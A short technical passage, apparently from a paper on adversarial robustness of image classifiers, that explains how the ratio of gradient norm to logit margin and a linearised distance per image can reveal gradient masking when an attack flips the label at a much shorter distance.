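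Dividing the norm by the margin detects differences in logit scale, such as those caused by distillation. The most useful form of this ratio is the linearised distance for each image. This distance can't detect masking on its own, since a gradient of zero makes it infinite, but an attack can test it. If the attack changes the label at a much shorter distance, the gradient at that image is a poor guide to the network's robustness.
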